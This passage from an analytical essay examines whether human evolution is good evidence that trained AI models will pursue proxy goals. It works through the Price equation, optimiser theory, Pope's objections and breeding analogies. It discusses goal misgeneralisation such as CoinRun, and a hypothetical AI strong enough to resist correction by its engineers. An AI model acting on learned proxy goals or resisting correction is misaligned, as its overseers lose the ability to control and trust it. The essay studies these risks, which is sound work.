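2. These traits included tastes and attachments that helped people leave descendants at the time, although hardly anyone was trying to leave as many as possible.
3. In new conditions, the same tastes and attachments lead people to do things that leave fewer descendants, such as using contraception.
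4. Training strengthens whatever features of a network raise its score on the training examples.
5. So training can produce a model whose motives raise its score during training but lead to something else later.

This version keeps the claim about proxies, which experiments such as CoinRun have since demonstrated in trained agents. It drops the idea that humans betrayed selection's aim, because selection had none. The gap in human evolution is between the direction in which selection tended and what humans pursue, whereas AI engineers worry about a gap between what a designer wants and what the product pursues. Human evolution had no designer, so it can't show how well a designer would succeed at instilling a particular motive.

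Steve Byrnes thinks the main point can be made without evolution. In his answer to a forum question, *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), he argued, much as Turner did, that training a model on a reward need not give it the goal of getting that reward. He added that evolution is only one example of this.

### The Price equation

Selection and training do have some mathematics in common. Much of it starts from an equation that George Price published in 1970, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

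change in average = Cov(fitness, trait) + average of (fitness × change from parent to offspring)

Fitness here is relative fitness, a type's number of offspring divided by the population average. Cov is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if types with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring.

Suppose half the squirrels in a wood bury 10 nuts a day and have a relative fitness of 0.8, while the other half bury 20 and have a relative fitness of 1.2. The average is 15 nuts a day. Suppose also that the offspring of the second group bury only 19.

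- The average of fitness times nuts is ½ × 0.8 × 10 + ½ × 1.2 × 20 = 16. Subtracting 15 gives a covariance of 1.
- The change from parent to offspring is −1 for the heavy hoarders and 0 for the others, so the second term is ½ × 1.2 × (−1) = −0.6.

The equation predicts a rise of 0.4. A direct count agrees, because light hoarders now make up 40 per cent of the population and heavy hoarders 60 per cent, and 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 19 = 15.4. (If the trait is fitness itself, the first term becomes the variance in fitness, as in Fisher's theorem.)

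The count had to agree with the Price equation, because the equation only rearranges the definition of a change in an average, and no observation could contradict it. It would hold just as well if lightning had happened to kill more of the light hoarders. The equation separates the contribution of differences in reproduction from that of changes in transmission.

### One form for many algorithms

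The biologist Steven Frank extends this bookkeeping to machine learning. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that one can write each step of selection, and of most learning algorithms, as

change = M × f + b + noise

The force f is the slope of performance. The metric M rescales the step. The bias b covers changes that don't come from the present slope, such as momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps.

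For the squirrels, f is the rise in fitness per extra nut, 0.4 ÷ 10 = 0.04, and M is the variance in nuts buried, which is 25. Their product is 1, the same as the covariance, and b is the −0.6 from transmission. For gradient descent on w² at w = 3, performance is the negative of the loss, so f is −6. M is the step size of 0.1, and the product is −0.6, which takes w to 2.4. An engineer picks the step size, whereas selection depends on the variation a population already has. If every squirrel buried 15 nuts, M would be 0 and selection could not change the average.

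Frank says the law is not an empirical hypothesis. It doesn't require improvement, and holds equally for the step size of 1.1 that makes the loss rise. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) objects that Frank's law only classifies algorithms. It can label the parts of an optimiser, but it doesn't identify what kind of population, if any, would evolve the way the optimiser moves.

### When selection takes gradient steps

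A simple kind of selection does follow the slope, at least on average. Suppose a program at w = 3 makes two copies of itself, at 3.01 and 2.99, and keeps one. Their losses are 9.0601 and 8.9401. Such a small difference seldom decides the outcome, so suppose that the better copy survives 53 per cent of the time. The average movement is then

0.01 × (0.47 − 0.53) = −0.0006

At w = 1.5 the slope is half as steep and the losses differ by half as much. If the better copy's advantage also halves, to 51.5 per cent, the average movement is −0.0003. The average movement is then proportional to the slope, as in gradient descent with a step size of 0.0001, although the program never calculates a slope. The average value of w takes about 1,100 generations to fall from 3 to 2.4, a change that gradient descent made in one step, and w moves the wrong way in nearly half of the generations.

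The result depends on several assumptions:

- a copy's fitness does not depend on what the other copies are like
- the trait varies continuously
- mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction
- each copy has a single parent.

Human evolution met none of these conditions exactly. The first condition matters most, because without it selection can make a population less fit, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

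Grimmer reviews earlier proofs of this kind, including one by Kucharavy and colleagues (2023) that derives ordinary gradient descent with random batches from a standard model in population genetics. *Direct From Darwin* covers a wider family of optimisers. It starts from a large asexual population whose traits vary continuously and whose make-up changes predictably, and divides it into small subpopulations that drift at random. Some of the variation that mutation adds in each generation appears as differences within a subpopulation, and the rest must appear as random movement of the subpopulation's average. For example, if mutation adds a variance of 0.04 and the variance within the subpopulation grows by 0.01, the random movement has a variance of 0.03.

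Adding noise of exactly this size makes gradient descent faithfully simulate such a population. The same is true of several versions of Newton's method, which adjusts each step for curvature. Adam, a popular optimiser for neural networks, also needs a change to its momentum term.

Grimmer's result is useful to biologists who want to simulate evolution, but it gives little support to the argument about AI. The derivation doesn't describe human ancestors, because they reproduced sexually. More importantly, all these equations track quantities such as nuts buried or the value of a parameter. None has a term for the goals of a squirrel or a model, so we can't use them to infer what a system pursues from how it came to score well.

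### Differences that the equations leave out

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out that natural selection puts much less information into a genome than gradient descent puts into a network's parameters. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA letters, or 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up about 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much as the genome. Each life also provides very little information for selection, because the only feedback is how many copies the whole genome leaves. Gradient descent calculates a separate correction for every parameter from every batch of text.

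Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, think this undermines the analogy. They argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns during life. They compare evolution to training a program that then trains a network. It would not be surprising if the network's habits were hard to predict from the outer program's objective, but that would be weak evidence about what happens when engineers train the network directly. They expect direct training, which gives finer control, to tie a model's behaviour much more closely to its training data.

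Yudkowsky and Soares draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same difference. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and the simplest way for a small genome to achieve this was to build people who really were good friends. Gradient descent can fit a vast number of separate patterns of friendly conversation into a network, so the simple solution is less necessary.

Finer control makes a model fit its training examples more closely, as Barnett and colleagues say, but several motives might fit those examples equally well. Neither side can therefore settle the dispute by comparing sizes, and only experiments on networks can show which motive a network learns.

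The explanation about squirrels is also weaker when applied to language models. Selection could not have given squirrels a wish to spread their genes, because their brains had no way to represent it, but a language model has read a great deal about what people want before reinforcement learning begins. Yudkowsky and Soares correctly reply that a model need not "become truly friendly to understand friendliness". This is a weaker argument than the one about squirrels, because it shows only that a model might not become friendly, rather than that it could not.

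Barnett and colleagues suggest human learning as a closer parallel to training, since both change the connections that produce behaviour. A child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will reliably grow up to condemn it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that culture has such effects only because of the particular brains it works on, and that a different species would respond differently to the same upbringing. This is a fair objection to raising an AI "like a child", but it counts just as much against predicting an AI's motives from what selection did to primates.

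### Pope's two objections

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, an essay by Quintin Pope (2023), criticises the analogy more thoroughly. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general while the methods for controlling its aims stop working. People who expect this often point to humans, whose abilities grew enormously in what was, by evolutionary standards, a short time.

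Pope attributes the jump in human capabilities to the easing of a bottleneck in passing learning between generations. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Before culture, nearly everything a person learned was lost at death. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of it, culture advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers don't discard the results of billions of learning steps before each step of an outer process, so Pope sees no similar gain available to AI from retaining learning that was previously lost.

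The second objection concerns goals. In the CoinRun experiment, the same agent was tested before and after the coin was moved. Pope argues that human history contains no such test. The brain of a modern person who loves ice cream learned from modern rewards, including the pleasure of ice cream; that person did not grow up on the savannah and then move to a city. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore separate training runs on different data.

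This is correct about brains, but the genome did move to a new environment. The genes that make sugar pleasant spread when sugar was scarce and now operate where it is plentiful. If the genome is the product of evolution, its nearest counterpart in AI is the training set-up, including the reward rule, rather than the trained model. In that case, human evolution illustrates a more limited danger, that a reward rule which works well in one environment may reinforce the wrong behaviour in another.

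Pope concludes that evolution gives no reason to expect either a sudden jump or badly misdirected goals in AI. In his comparison, a car company run by "insane space clowns" uses landmines as hubcaps, and its cars explode. Other car makers can learn nothing from this, because they know the cause and can easily avoid it.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that if humans had gained their abilities gradually over millions of years and had consciously tried to spread their genes, people would surely have become less worried about AI, so observing the opposite must be some evidence for worry. It also argues that the idea of separate training runs offers little reassurance, because it implies that a system's goals depend heavily on the details of its training, which developers keep changing.

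The test shows that the evidence has some strength, but Pope may still be nearly right that it has none. Suppose that a gap between human motives and fitness had a 99 per cent chance of arising if trained systems usually depart from their training aims, and a 90 per cent chance if they seldom do. The second figure is high because death and relearning would nearly guarantee the gap anyway. Observing the gap then multiplies the odds that trained systems usually depart from their aims by only 99 ÷ 90 = 1.1. If Pope's mechanism explained less, so that the second figure were 50 per cent, the odds would roughly double. The dispute is therefore partly about how well anyone understands why humans turned out as they did. Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, but notes that Steven Pinker and some other psychologists think learning during life matters less.

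### Breeders and dogs

AI engineers are more like breeders than like natural selection, because they choose both the environment and what counts as success. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* points to loyal dogs and meaty livestock as evidence that breeding mostly works. The optimist would expect dogs bred for both intelligence and friendliness to stay roughly friendly even as they became cleverer than people. Training should work better still, since engineers can specify billions of desired outputs, and no breeder could produce an animal that speaks perfect English.

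The pessimist replies by citing the hens that pecked their neighbours and an experiment that selected insects for small group size, in which the insects ate larvae instead of breeding less. The optimist accepts both cases but blames the breeders for not considering what their selection rule would favour. The hens support this explanation, since deaths fell sharply once breeders selected whole families. But those breeders could see from the dead hens that something was wrong. The pessimist worries mainly about a model that only seems good to the people judging it, who would have no such warning.

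Dog breeding also provides no evidence of what a friendly animal would do with power over its owners, because no breeder has tested that. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the central difficulty. In a passage Barnett and colleagues quote, they write that engineers can test their methods only while an AI is too weak to resist correction, but the methods must still work once it is strong enough to resist. Barnett and colleagues object to the sharp division between "before" and "after". They expect many intermediate stages, in which an AI can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and think engineers could find and fix problems during those stages. The disagreement is about how quickly AI will improve and whether problems at one stage resemble those at the next. The history of dogs and humans provides little evidence about either question.

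### What one case can support

Human evolution is a counterexample to the claim that a process which favours some result must produce agents that want that result. A single CoinRun agent is a clearer counterexample, because nobody disputes which part of the system was trained or what the reward was.

Human evolution is much weaker evidence of how often such divergence happens. Someone who thought every rate of divergence from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, and then learned of one randomly chosen process that had produced it, could be 95 per cent sure only that the rate lay between about 16 and 99 per cent. Writers also chose human evolution knowing how it had turned out, rather than at random, and it differs from training in the ways described above. Other animals add little evidence because they could not have represented their own fitness.

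The analogy is weakest as a guide to which goals a model would learn instead of the intended ones. Studying human taste buds, for example, would not have revealed that an agent trained to find a yellow line would choose a yellow gem over a red line. Yudkowsky and Soares think that evolution would almost certainly not produce the same results if it started again from jellyfish, and they advise caution with biological analogies in general. Barnett and colleagues object that the book's theory makes no testable predictions about existing AI systems. This objection is too strong when applied to the modest claim that models can learn proxies, which Langosco and colleagues tested. It is fairer when applied to the prediction that an AI's preferences will be strange in some unspecified way, since very few observations would count against that.
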